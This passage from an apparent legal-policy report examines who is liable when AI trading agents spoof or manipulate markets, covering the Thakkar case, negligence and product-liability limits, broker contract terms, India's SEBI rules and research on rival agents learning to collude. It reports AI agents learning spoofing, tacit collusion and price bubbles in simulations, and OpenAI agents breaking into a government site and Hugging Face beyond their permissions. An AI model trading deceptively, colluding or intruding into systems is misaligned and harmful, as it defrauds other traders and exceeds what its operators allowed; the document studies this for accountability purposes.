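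Sarao was the main witness against Thakkar. He testified that Thakkar had drafted a contract recording that Sarao did not want certain orders to be filled, and that Thakkar knew enough about trading to realize what the program was for. But he also conceded that the two men had never agreed to spoof the market or discussed a particular trade, and that Sarao alone decided when to use the function. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy mid-trial because there was too little evidence of an agreement.

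The jury could not agree on the other charges, with ten of the twelve jurors reportedly favoring acquittal. On April 23, 2019, the government moved to drop the case instead of retrying it, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019).

The CFTC continued with a civil case, which the parties settled in August 2020. According to Rosen (2020), in *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*, the agency permanently dropped its claims against Thakkar. Edge alone had to pay $72,600, which was its $24,200 fee plus a penalty of twice that amount. It also had to stop selling the program, give up the source code and stay out of programming for futures traders for two years.

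This settlement is weak authority on what a programmer must know. The consent order found that Edge had known Sarao planned to spoof, but no court tested that finding at trial, and Edge had little reason to contest the wording because it was winding down. A company also knows things through its people, and the CFTC had just dropped its case against the person who ran Edge.

### What aiding and abetting requires

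Hartman, in *Will “Aiding and Abetting” Claims Extend the Net of Spoofing Liability?*, explains the test that applied to Thakkar. Somebody else must have broken the law. The accused must have known that this person intended to do so, must have wanted to help, and must have done something that helped. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court added that the accused must have known early enough to walk away.

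Thakkar's company clearly helped, so the dispute was about what he knew and wanted. Sarao's evidence was essentially his belief that Thakkar should have "put two and two together". Prosecutors also pointed out that Thakkar had sat on a CFTC advisory subcommittee on automated trading, which discussed spoofing.

The best evidence against Thakkar was probably the function itself, which kept giving up an order's place in the queue and canceled the order as soon as it began to trade. It is hard to see why an honest trader would want that. But the odd specification proved only that a programmer could have worked out its purpose, and prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Thakkar had worked it out.

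The supplier of a general-purpose model, such as a language model that customers can use for trading, is much further from liability. In *Braman v. The CME Group* (2015), which Hartman discusses, traders accused exchanges of aiding spoofers. The judge dismissed the claim because the traders alleged only that the exchanges knew about high-frequency trading in general, which is legal. The Supreme Court took a similar view of gun manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), holding unanimously that selling a lawful product through the usual channels, knowing that some dealers will break the law, is not by itself aiding them.

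| | Edge | Company D | General-purpose model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did it build for? | One trader, to his specification | Trading firms | Anyone |
| Where did the spoofing feature come from? | The customer asked for it | The model learned it | The supplier built none |
| Did it know of a customer's plan to spoof? | Disputed | No known plan existed | Usually not |
| Was there a guilty trader to help? | Yes, Sarao | None known | Only if a customer spoofs |

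A general supplier would come closer to Thakkar's position if its staff learned that a customer was spoofing and then improved the tool for that purpose. Company D, the designer in the running case, knew more than most suppliers about how a model behaved, but it didn't know of any plan to spoof. D can't be an accomplice to spoofing unless a trader is guilty of it.

### Negligence and purely financial loss

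Traders who lost money can sue the agent's designer for negligence without identifying a spoofer. They must prove that the designer owed them a duty of care, that the designer took less care than a reasonable designer would have, and that this caused their loss. In California, AB 316 stops the designer from using the agent's autonomy as a defense, but the traders must still prove all three points.

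Duty is the hardest part to establish, because the traders lost only money. Courts readily find a duty to avoid injuring strangers or damaging their property, but are much more reluctant when the loss is purely financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles neighborhood, and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses couldn't recover their lost income through a negligence claim.

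The usual justification for limiting the designer's liability for financial losses is that such losses have no natural limit. A fall in one futures contract also hurts people who trade related shares and options, so the designer could owe money to thousands of people it had never dealt with. This concern is reasonable, but it is weaker for the traders on the other side of the agents' small orders, because there are few of them and the exchange's records identify each one.

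English courts also restrict claims for purely financial loss. A claimant normally has to show that the defendant took on responsibility toward them, for example by giving advice that it knew they would rely on. A designer may well have taken on responsibility toward the firms that bought its agent, but will rarely have done so toward other traders in the market with whom it never communicated.

In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and technology specialists, published a draft legal statement for consultation on how English private law applies to harm from AI. Under the draft, AI has no legal personality, so a claimant must find a responsible person or company, and ordinary principles such as negligence determine who that is. The taskforce's statements don't bind judges, but the High Court followed an earlier one on cryptoassets. The new statement may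 reduce arguments about whether the law applies to AI at all, but it can't by itself remove the limits on claims for financial loss.

### Is a trading agent a defective product?

Product liability often lets an injured person win without proving carelessness. They must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. US law recognizes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. In many states, the last two depend on whether the design or warning was reasonable, which makes these claims similar to negligence claims.

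A trading agent might have a design defect if its reward counted only profit when a version that also penalized misleading orders was available at a reasonable cost. Byrd's steered agents would help a claimant show that such a version was possible, but the designer would respond that those agents gave up profit and that Byrd's detector could have missed some tactics.

US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed, but not those about the ideas the app expressed.

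The revised EU Product Liability Directive settles this point for Europe. EU countries must have national rules in place by December 9, 2026, and the rules cover products that reach the market after that date. The directive:

- counts software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer
- tells courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety
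- lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect if it refuses
- prevents manufacturers from excluding this liability by contract

The directive doesn't help traders, although its disclosure rule would be ideal for obtaining a designer's test results. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. Its preamble expressly excludes purely financial loss. Trading firms couldn't claim anyway, because only individuals can.

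In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It would have covered any kind of loss that national law compensates, so it could have helped some traders. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

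The withdrawal left these claims to each country's law. French law compensates financial loss caused by fault fairly broadly, but the main German negligence provision protects a list of rights that does not include wealth as such. Two traders with identical losses from the same agent could therefore get different results in France and Germany. Even under the withdrawn proposal, claimants would still have had to prove fault, and the disclosure power would probably not have applied because the EU's AI Act does not list trading agents as high-risk.

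In the US, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or failure to warn. Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the narrower AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. It would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems, according to *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026). Both remain proposals, and the second wouldn't cover an agent that misleads a market through orders it is allowed to send.

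### Contracts that push the risk to the deployer

The firms that buy an agent have a contract with the designer, so they don't have the same difficulty establishing a duty. But the designer usually wrote the contract, and software suppliers commonly refuse to promise that a product is fit for a particular purpose, require the customer to comply with all trading laws, and cap their liability at about a year's fees. Some also make the customer cover claims that outsiders bring against the supplier.

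Suppose Firm A pays D $300,000 a year under a contract that caps D's liability at one year's fees, and the flash crash costs A $2 million in compensation. A can recover at most $300,000 from D, even if D was entirely to blame. If A also promised to cover outsiders' claims against D, A may have to pay for D's defense.

There is a decent argument for such terms between professionals, because the deployer decides how much money to give the agent, which markets it trades in and when to stop it, and the price presumably reflects who bears the risk. The argument is much weaker when the designer knows about a risk and the deployer doesn't, because Firm A can't negotiate a price for a risk that D has seen and not mentioned.

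The law puts some limits on D's ability to exclude liability by contract. A California statute bars contracts that excuse a party from responsibility for its own fraud, and English courts don't allow them either. English law also requires many exclusions in standard business contracts to be reasonable. A contract between A and D doesn't bind the traders on the other side of the market, who never signed it, but the rules on financial loss limit their claims.

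### When a developer's own agents caused harm in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 involved agents that OpenAI was running itself. In June, one entered an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. In July, about 700 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI had both designed and deployed the agents, so it could not blame a customer. Lopez similarly notes that California knew whom to sue in the Hugging Face case because the agents belonged to OpenAI.

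California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities on November 16 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. He accuses the company of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignoring warning signs and misleading the public, and he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

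This case is about how people at a company behaved, and Bonta doesn't need to show that an agent intended anything. The money at stake may be small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that the complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up related profits. But an order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more than the money.

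An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI in September. The group argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in knowingly or in "willful blindness". So even lawyers who want companies held responsible for their agents thought it prudent to allege a human state of mind. Both suits are at an early stage.

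Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators should start with what managers decided rather than why a model misbehaved. Calling an agent "rogue", in their view, helps the company present the harm as something nobody could have anticipated. This is good advice for civil cases about carelessness, but it doesn't solve the problem for crimes that require intent, because a manager who lets a risky test continue may still not want anyone's systems broken into.

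Nobody has faced charges in Australia. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that offenses such as unauthorized access are hard to apply to AI agents, because a prosecutor would have to show that a person or company had the intent or knowledge. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties.

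The government has accepted a recommendation to consider, but not yet to create, a new offense of "failure to prevent". It would apply when an AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. It could cover a designer even when its customers run the agent. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, the lawyer Joseph Hall asks whether anything can substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. The proposed offense is one possible answer, though its usefulness here would depend largely on whether "harmful conduct" included orders that mislead a market.

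OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach drew almost as much criticism as the breach itself. Its security team had documented the incident by August 12 but didn't email the agency responsible until September 10, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A prompt email would have let the agency fix its website sooner, but it couldn't have prevented the break-in. Company D's silence was worse in this respect, because D could have spoken up before anyone lost money.

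### What Company D's silence means

D's silence about its tests is strong evidence that D was careless, though it doesn't make D an accomplice. If D had thought there was even one chance in a thousand of a $12 million loss, the expected loss was $12,000, far more than the cost of writing to warn two customers.

D's best defense, that A and B are professionals, is unconvincing here. US courts often excuse a manufacturer from warning expert users about dangers they already know, and researchers had published experiments on learned spoofing years earlier. But a firm that knows trading agents can learn to spoof would still want to know that the agent it is buying has done so.

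Customer A would have a better claim than customer B. A tested its agent, so it would probably have taken a warning seriously and looked for the pattern. B ignored two alerts from the exchange, and D could argue that B would have ignored a warning too. B might answer that the alerts would have meant more to staff who knew about D's tests, but it would need evidence that its staff had read the alerts.

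The traders who lost the $12 million would find it much harder to win a claim against D, despite what it knew, because the law limits recovery for purely financial loss. They would do better to pursue A and B, who could then try to recover from D part of what they pay. Nothing suggests that D supplied Customer U's agent, so D's silence is relevant only to the losses that A's and B's orders caused.

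How much A and B can recover may depend on what D told them. A seller generally has no duty to disclose problems to another business, but California courts make exceptions when the seller alone knows an important fact, actively hides it or discloses only part of the truth. If D's sales documents claimed that the model had passed its conduct tests, and someone at D knew about the pattern, A and B could sue for fraud, and the cap on D's liability might not protect it. If D had the results but nobody had read them, D was careless but not dishonest, and the cap would probably apply.

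## The customer who gives the agent its instructions

Customer U did less than anyone else in the running case, typing six words and leaving the rest to an agent from Broker K. But the orders came from U's account, and U kept whatever the agent earned. US brokers that offer trading agents want customers to be responsible for everything the agent does. India's regulator puts much more of the responsibility on the broker.

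### What a user controls and can know

The customer chooses the goal and how much money the agent can use. Some platforms offer finer limits. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026), which compares the terms of several platforms, reports that Coinbase customers can cap the size of each trade and choose which assets the agent may trade.

Whether the user has to approve each trade is the setting that matters most for spoofing. With approvals on, a spoofing strategy would hardly work, because the price would move while the user read each request, and the user would see requests to sell large amounts they didn't want to sell. With approvals off, the user's main power is to stop the agent. But under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release contract for employees testing the company's own agent, pausing the agent doesn't cancel orders it has already sent, so a user who paused a spoofing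 agent could leave its large orders in the order book.

Typed instructions are weaker than built-in limits. In February 2026, a crypto trading bot called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holdings instead of a small tip, even though its creator had told it to "make no mistakes". The bot reported that the holdings were worth about $250,000. So typing "and don't break any rules" might not have given U much assurance.

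Users also know very little about why the agent behaves as it does. They can see their trades and order history, but not the agent's training or how other traders react to its orders. A user who has never heard of spoofing may see nothing suspicious in a long list of cancelled orders.

### When an instruction becomes evidence of guilt

Since many agents take instructions in ordinary English, a user's exact words may be the best evidence of what they wanted. These invented instructions range from harmless to incriminating:

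| Instruction | What it suggests about the user |
|---|---|
| "Make as much as you can" | Wants a profit, like any honest customer |
| "Get the price down before you buy" | Unclear, since it could mean waiting for a dip |
| "Do whatever works, I don't care about the rules" | May be consciously ignoring a serious risk |
| "Make it look as if everyone is selling, then buy" | Wants to mislead other traders |
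| "Show big sell orders and pull them before they trade" | Intends to cancel before execution |

A user who types the last instruction has described spoofing, and using software is no defense, just as it wasn't for Coscia. "Make it look as if everyone is selling" is nearly as incriminating. The user hasn't mentioned cancelling, but someone who wants to buy has no reason to want large sell orders to trade, so a jury could infer that the user meant them to be cancelled. "Get the price down" would need support from other evidence, such as earlier messages showing that the user understood how order books work.

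U's own instruction shows neither intent nor recklessness. A small-print warning that U never read doesn't show that U consciously ignored the risk, though a regulator might argue that U had been warned. Robinhood's agreement for testers, for example, includes a warning that the agent's orders may amount to spoofing or layering.

The hardest case is a user who starts innocently, notices the pattern and lets the agent continue. What the user understood matters more than how much they saw. A user who sees many cancellations and suspects nothing is careless at most. One who suspects that the orders are misleading people, and avoids opening the agent's log for that reason, may be willfully blind, which can count as knowledge. A user who understands the scheme and leaves the agent running because it is profitable is probably reckless and may have intent, a point that *Coscia* left open.

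The user must also have the guilty state of mind when an order enters the order book. Suppose the agent completes 40 rounds of misleading orders before the user reads its log and 60 afterward. Reading the log can make the user responsible for the later 60 rounds, but not for the first 40.

| Situation | State of mind a court could find | Criminal case | Regulator's case | Claims by traders who lost money |
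|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a lawful, open-ended goal | A wish for profit | None | None in the US, possible breach in the EU | Weak negligence claim |
| Asks for a false picture of supply or demand | Intent to mislead, often with intent to cancel | Spoofing or fraud | Spoofing or manipulation | Good claim if they can prove the loss |
| Understands the pattern and lets it run | Recklessness, perhaps intent | Possible but difficult | Manipulation by fraud or deceit | Possible claim for later losses |

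There is little precedent, and lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing in LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), think it is unclear who, if anyone, has the required mental state when an autonomous agent makes the trading decisions. This is a fair assessment when the customer gives an open-ended instruction, but there is less uncertainty when the customer asks for fake sell orders.

### How brokers' terms put losses on customers

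All the platforms in Finder's comparison place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. A Robinhood spokesperson said more bluntly in Adoni's *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (2026) that customers are "solely responsible for how the agents are built and any resulting actions ..."

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* covers accounts that customers connect to an outside company's agent. Customers accept all risk for the agent's trades and must make sure it is "operating as intended". Yet Robinhood warns on the same page that these agents "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". If the warning is accurate, an ordinary customer seems unlikely to be able to meet that responsibility. Robinhood itself doesn't control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents, according to its *Put institutional power to work*.

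The brokerage Public goes further. Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, customers must:

- check the agent's instructions before activating it
- monitor it and act immediately to limit any losses
- defend Public against claims arising from their use of the service and cover its losses, including lawyers' fees

Public also refuses to pay for most kinds of damage and caps the rest at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If the customer paid nothing, the cap is presumably zero. The customer's promise to cover Public's losses is the most dangerous term for the customer, because it has no cap. If other traders sue Public over an agent's orders and Public wins after spending $100,000 on lawyers, a customer with $5,000 in the account could owe the full legal bill.

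These terms are easier to defend for the product Public actually sells. Its software turns a customer's request into specific transactions, which the customer reviews and confirms before anything runs. A customer who confirms "buy $100 of this share whenever it falls 2%" knows roughly what will happen, unlike one who tells an agent to "make as much as you can."

### What the terms can't do

A contract can settle whether a broker or its customer pays, but it can't establish criminal intent. Robinhood's testers accept full responsibility for any spoofing by the agent "regardless of whether you intended it", yet a prosecutor would still have to prove intent. The contract also doesn't bind the traders on the other side of the market.

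Brokers also can't contract out of their duties to regulators. Debevoise points out that FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, and that firms remain responsible for compliance when they use generative AI. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer Adoni interviewed, said that "The AI did it" is no defense to inadequate surveillance.

The extent of those duties is less clear when the customer brings an outside agent. Foster and Sherman (2026), two of the House Democrats who wrote to the SEC in June, asked whether a customer's use of such an agent relieves the broker of any of its obligations. They requested an answer by July 31, and a blogger at elmerdata.ai found no public response two weeks after that deadline. K itself supplied U's agent, so it would have difficulty arguing that the agent was an outside one.

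Other rules limit what a broker can enforce against its customer. US securities law voids terms that waive compliance with the law or with FINRA's rules, though that provision doesn't cover futures. In the UK, unfair terms don't bind consumers, and the FCA bars investment firms from excluding liabilities they owe clients under its rules. A UK broker whose poor monitoring broke those rules couldn't avoid liability by relying on a term that makes the customer "solely responsible". A customer's promise to cover the broker's losses would also be open to challenge if the customer had done nothing wrong.

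### India makes the broker answer for the algorithm provider

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) starts from the opposite assumption. Its 2025 circular to exchanges and brokers, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, treats the broker as the principal and the company providing the algorithm as the broker's agent, in the legal sense of a person who acts for somebody else. Because the agent is the company and not its software, SEBI avoids the problem that a program can't be a legal agent.

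The broker must get the exchange's permission for each algorithm and may deal only with providers that the exchange has accepted. Every algorithmic order carries an identifier from the exchange, and the exchange must be able to shut down a particular algorithm with a kill switch. The broker is "solely responsible" for handling customers' complaints about algorithmic trading and for monitoring its connections for prohibited activity. That does not make the broker solely responsible for every loss, and nothing in the circular excuses a customer who asks for manipulation.

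SEBI has stricter requirements for "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user can't see or reproduce. The provider must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on each algorithm, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. A trained neural network would almost certainly count as a black box. If an agent keeps learning while it trades, its logic arguably changes every day, so a strict reading would make such agents impractical. SEBI doesn't explain whether an update to an underlying language model counts as a change.

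Customers who write their own algorithms have to register them only if they exceed a set number of orders per second. On the day of the flash crash, Sarao's layering program averaged only a few order changes a second, so a similar program might not have to be registered if the threshold is well above that rate.

The circular was due to apply from August 2025, but SEBI (2025) postponed it to October after requests from brokers and algorithm vendors. Brokers that were ready went live on October 1, while the others had to meet a series of milestones, according to NISM's *Regulatory Alert* (2025).

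A broader SEBI rule, Regulation 16C, which was added by the *Intermediaries (Amendment) Regulations, 2025*, applies to any SEBI-regulated person that uses AI tools, whether it designed them or obtained them elsewhere. According to the legal publisher SCC Online (2025), the firm is solely responsible for the security of investors' data, for the output it relies on, and for complying with the law. An ordinary customer isn't a regulated firm, so the rule adds nothing to U's responsibilities. It would probably cover a broker that supplied its own agent, but if a customer connected an outside agent, the broker could argue that the customer was the one using AI.

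India's approach suits learned spoofing better than the US terms do, because a broker can test an agent and compare its behavior across many accounts. But under it, brokers will offer fewer agents, and customers will wait longer for them.

### Should users pay because they profit?

Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, told Adoni that someone who gives an AI agent permission to trade is responsible "as though you did it yourself". U chose to use the agent and would have kept any profits, so it seems unfair to leave strangers with the losses.

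But a person who placed and cancelled the orders by hand would have known what they were doing, and U didn't. U also had no practical way to test the agent for spoofing. U could have kept approvals on or declined to use the agent, but those precautions would mostly help a user who already suspected a problem, and K was offering autonomous trading as a feature.

U's profit is also a weak reason to make U pay for all the losses, though it is a good reason to make U return the profit itself. In Byrd's simulation, the spoofing agent kept less than 1% of what the order-book traders lost. If the same were true of U, a profit of $8,000 would mean losses of more than $800,000. K profits from its customers' trading too, so the profit argument also applies to K.

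Giving up a profit is different from being punished. Suppose U's agent made $8,000 in the six minutes and would have made $1,000 without the large sell orders. If U gives up $7,000, U is as well off as they would have been with honest trading. Any fine on top of that is a penalty and needs some fault to justify it.

CME imposed both remedies in a recent case. Nikolova (2026) reports in *CME Group suspends, fines UK retail trader for rule violations* that the exchange found Magrino Bini had arranged milk futures trades between his own account and a fund account he controlled, which moved $3,040 to him. CME ordered him to pay $3,040 in restitution and a separate $50,000 fine. Bini had arranged the trades deliberately, missed two interviews and withheld records. U did nothing comparable, so only repayment would be appropriate.

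Under US law, U might even keep the $8,000 if nobody intended to spoof and nobody was reckless. A regulator can sometimes recover money from an innocent person who received the proceeds of someone else's violation, but only if there was a violation. The other traders could try to sue for the money, but U would reply that each trade was a valid contract. The EU's Article 12 gives a fairer result, since regulators can order the person responsible for misleading orders to give up the profit even if nobody was at fault.

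### The position of Customer U and Broker K

On the known facts, U committed no crime and broke no US rule against manipulation. Under California's AB 316, U couldn't blame the agent, but the traders would still have to show that U was careless, and using a broker's product for its advertised purpose isn't careless. If an EU regulator found a breach, U should give up the gain but pay no fine. U's position would be very different if K's records showed that U had understood the pattern on an earlier day and left the agent on.

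K bears more responsibility because it chose the agent, could have limited the size of the agent's orders, and holds the logs. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, so a broker can use such records to look for manipulation as well as to settle complaints.

K's monitoring should also have flagged U. Finder reports that about 200,000 Robinhood customers with agent accounts had traded a total of $1.6 billion, an average of about $8,000 each. A single retail account with 5% of all the resting sell orders in a futures market is very unusual, and K had reason to look at the account even if K knew nothing about spoofing.

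Nothing suggests that K knew of the pattern, so it is not guilty of spoofing either. If the pattern appeared only during those six minutes, K's staff may have had too little time to react, and regulators would look at its automatic limits. If the agent had been trading this way for days, K's failure to notice would be a serious lapse in supervision, and K should bear the regulatory penalty for it, whatever its terms say about U.

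## When several agents cause the harm together

Customer U's agent held only 5% of the resting sell orders, and it might have done no damage without the other two agents. Some harms arise only because several agents trade at the same time. One firm's agents may trade with each other and make a market look busier than it is, rival firms' agents may learn a joint strategy, or similar agents may all make the same mistake. US rules deal reasonably well with one firm's agents, but much less well with agents from rival firms.

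### One firm's agents trading with each other

Suppose a firm runs one agent that buys shares when the price is rising and another that sells them when the price looks too high. One morning the two agents trade 2,500 shares with each other, while everybody else trades 10,000. The public record shows 12,500 shares traded, but a fifth of that is the firm trading with itself. Nobody planned this, but if somebody had done so to make the share look popular, it would be a wash sale, which US securities law bans.

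FINRA calls these accidental trades self-trades and generally considers them genuine under *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations*. But brokers must have procedures reasonably designed to detect and prevent a pattern of self-trades by a single algorithm or by related ones. An isolated accident therefore breaks no rule, but a firm without these procedures can be in breach even if nobody there meant to fake volume.

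Whether two algorithms are related depends mainly on how the firm is organized. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) presumes that algorithms are related if they belong to the same smallest unit of the firm's internal controls, because the same people probably supervise them. A firm can rebut this by showing, for example, that effective information barriers separate the algorithms. The notice sets no amount of self-trading that is always safe. According to the SEC's 2013 notice of the proposed rule, FINRA warned that numerous trades between even unrelated algorithms might raise a presumption that the firm intended them.

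This is a good model for regulating autonomous agents. It doesn't require a finding of intent, and firms can comply with it, since software can cancel an order that is about to match another from the same firm. Self-trading is also a realistic problem, since a language model sometimes traded with itself in Nandi and colleagues' simulations.

The definition of "related" is the weak point. Two agents in separate departments may count as unrelated even if the firm trained them from the same model, and a shared model makes them more likely to respond to the market in similar ways. Barriers between their supervisors don't stop the agents from reacting to each other through prices. A careful firm would check for self-trades across all its agents.

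### How rival agents can learn to collude

When agents belong to rival firms, no firm supervises both. Another part of FINRA's rule bans a frequent pattern in which a party shows several orders on one side of the market, trades on the other side once supply or demand has shifted, and then cancels the first orders. This closely resembles layering. The text of the ban doesn't mention intent, but it requires the same party to show the orders and make the trades. If one firm's agent shows the sell orders and another firm's agent does the buying, neither firm completes the pattern alone. The ban also covers firms "acting in concert", but that would normally mean some understanding between them.

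Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether rival agents could learn to cooperate without an agreement. Their main experiments had two speculators who knew an asset's true value. The other participants were traders who bought and sold at random, investors who ignored news and bought less as the price rose, and a market maker who set the price after seeing the total orders.

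A simplified example shows why the two speculators would gain from holding back. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and every 100 shares they buy between them raises the price by $1. Both pay the final price.

| First speculator buys | Second speculator buys | Price rises by | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $8.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 | 300 | $6.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
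| 450 | 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

If both speculators consider only the current round, each buys 400 shares. In a cartel, each would buy 300 and earn more. But either could then earn even more by secretly buying 450, so a cartel needs some way to discourage cheating.

The researchers replaced the speculators with Q-learning agents. Each agent saw only the asset's current value and the previous round's price and value, chose among 15 order sizes, and learned from its own profit. The agents could not message each other. The researchers ran 1,000 separate sessions and ended each one only when neither agent had changed its strategy for a million consecutive rounds.

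When there was little random trading, the agents' profits were about 10% above the competitive level, roughly three-quarters of the way to a perfect cartel's. In the example, that would be about $1,750 each. The agents had in effect learned a threat. They traded cautiously while the price moved moderately, but after a large move both traded aggressively, which lowered both their profits. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more heavily for one round, it earned more in that round, but in the next round both agents traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers hid the previous price from the agents, the collusion disappeared, which is strong evidence that the agents were using the price to enforce the arrangement, at least in this simulated market.

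With a lot of random trading, the agents again earned more than competitors would, but without any threat. Heavy trading sometimes lost a lot of money through bad luck, and an agent that lost this way stopped trying it, so it never learned that heavy trading was usually profitable. Good luck had no lasting effect, because the agent kept repeating the lucky action until its estimate became accurate. Both agents ended up trading too cautiously, which happened to raise their joint profits. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". In both settings, the market became less liquid and prices reflected less of what the speculators knew.

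The two mechanisms seem quite different morally, because the first works like a cartel and the second is closer to a shared mistake. A regulator who looked only at profits couldn't tell them apart.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that colluding means having a secret agreement, so collusion without agreement or intent is a contradiction. He has a point about the word "collusion", and a firm whose agent trades cautiously has not deceived anybody. But his objection doesn't show that other investors are unharmed.

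There are better reasons to be cautious about applying these results to real markets. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues say that their speculators all used the same algorithm with identical settings, and that this helps collusion but isn't essential to it. Learning also took 20 million to 50 billion rounds, which at one round per second is about eight months to nearly 1,600 years. Firms could train their agents faster in simulators, but for the collusion to carry over, real rivals would have to behave like the ones in training. Collusion was also weaker with more speculators. The experiments are good evidence that rival agents can learn to collude, but not that they already do so in real markets.

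### Agents that inflate a price together

The same researchers have since studied agents that plan ahead by predicting how today's trades will affect later prices. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a simulated market where these agents trade alongside trend-followers, who buy because a price has been rising. After good news, the agents buy together and push the price above what the asset is worth. The trend-followers join in, and the agents sell to them before the price comes back down.

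This is harder to coordinate than cautious trading. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, identifies two obstacles. Once a bubble is large, the agents have an incentive to abandon the plan. If one agent spoils the plan early and no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it. When trend-following was strong, the simulated agents overcame both obstacles with a more elaborate version of the price-based threat, again without communicating.

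Goldstein thinks results like these carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because being in a laboratory doesn't change how an algorithm behaves. That is reasonable for the agents, but the results also depend on the trend-followers, and real trend-followers might change their strategy after losing money a few times.

A regulator would find it hard to blame any one firm for such a bubble, because the purchases are real and nobody planned it. Even under the EU's test for artificial prices, which doesn't require intent, each firm could argue that its own purchases were too small to move the price that far.

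### Why competition law leaves a gap

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a violation requires some kind of agreement. US courts have long held that rivals who merely watch and follow each other's prices do not break the law. One good reason is that a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore what its competitors charge.

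Enforcers have also assumed that people can rarely sustain a cartel without communicating, so they look for messages or other signs of a shared plan. Learning agents undermine that assumption, so Goldstein suggests that regulators may need a different approach for them. Azzutti and colleagues conclude that existing rules only partly cover the risks of AI trading, including this kind of collusion.

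Recent US cases and statutes have mostly dealt with landlords and hotels that use the same pricing software.

| Case or law | Result | Would it cover rival trading agents that learned to collude? |
|---|---|---|
| *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025) | Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by separately licensing the same pricing software | No |
| Justice Department case against RealPage, which recommends rents | RealPage agreed in a proposed 2025 settlement to limit its use of landlords' private data | No, unless a supplier pooled its customers' private data |
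| California's AB 325, in force since January 2026 | Bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt its prices | Probably not without an agreement or coercion |
| New York's law on rent-setting software, in force since December 2025 | Bans landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that coordinates them | No, because it covers only housing |

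AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust law. Plaintiffs must still allege facts that make an agreement plausible, but their complaint doesn't have to rule out that the defendants acted independently. That could help traders get a firm's messages and training records. It wouldn't help them win if those records showed no agreement.

These changes make it riskier for competitors to share software or data, but they do little about agents that reach the same result separately. Competition law also may not apply in some financial market cases. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out an antitrust suit over share offerings because it clashed with securities regulation.

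In a "hub-and-spoke conspiracy", a common supplier coordinates its customers. US courts generally also look for evidence of an understanding among the customers, so Dou and colleagues go too far legally in suggesting that speculators whose agents use similar underlying models are effectively forming one. In the running case, Firms A and B bought the same model from Company D, but nothing suggests that either knew about the other's purchase, so a conspiracy claim against them would probably fail. The claim would be much stronger if D had advertised that its agents avoid competing with each other.

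### Similar agents that react alike

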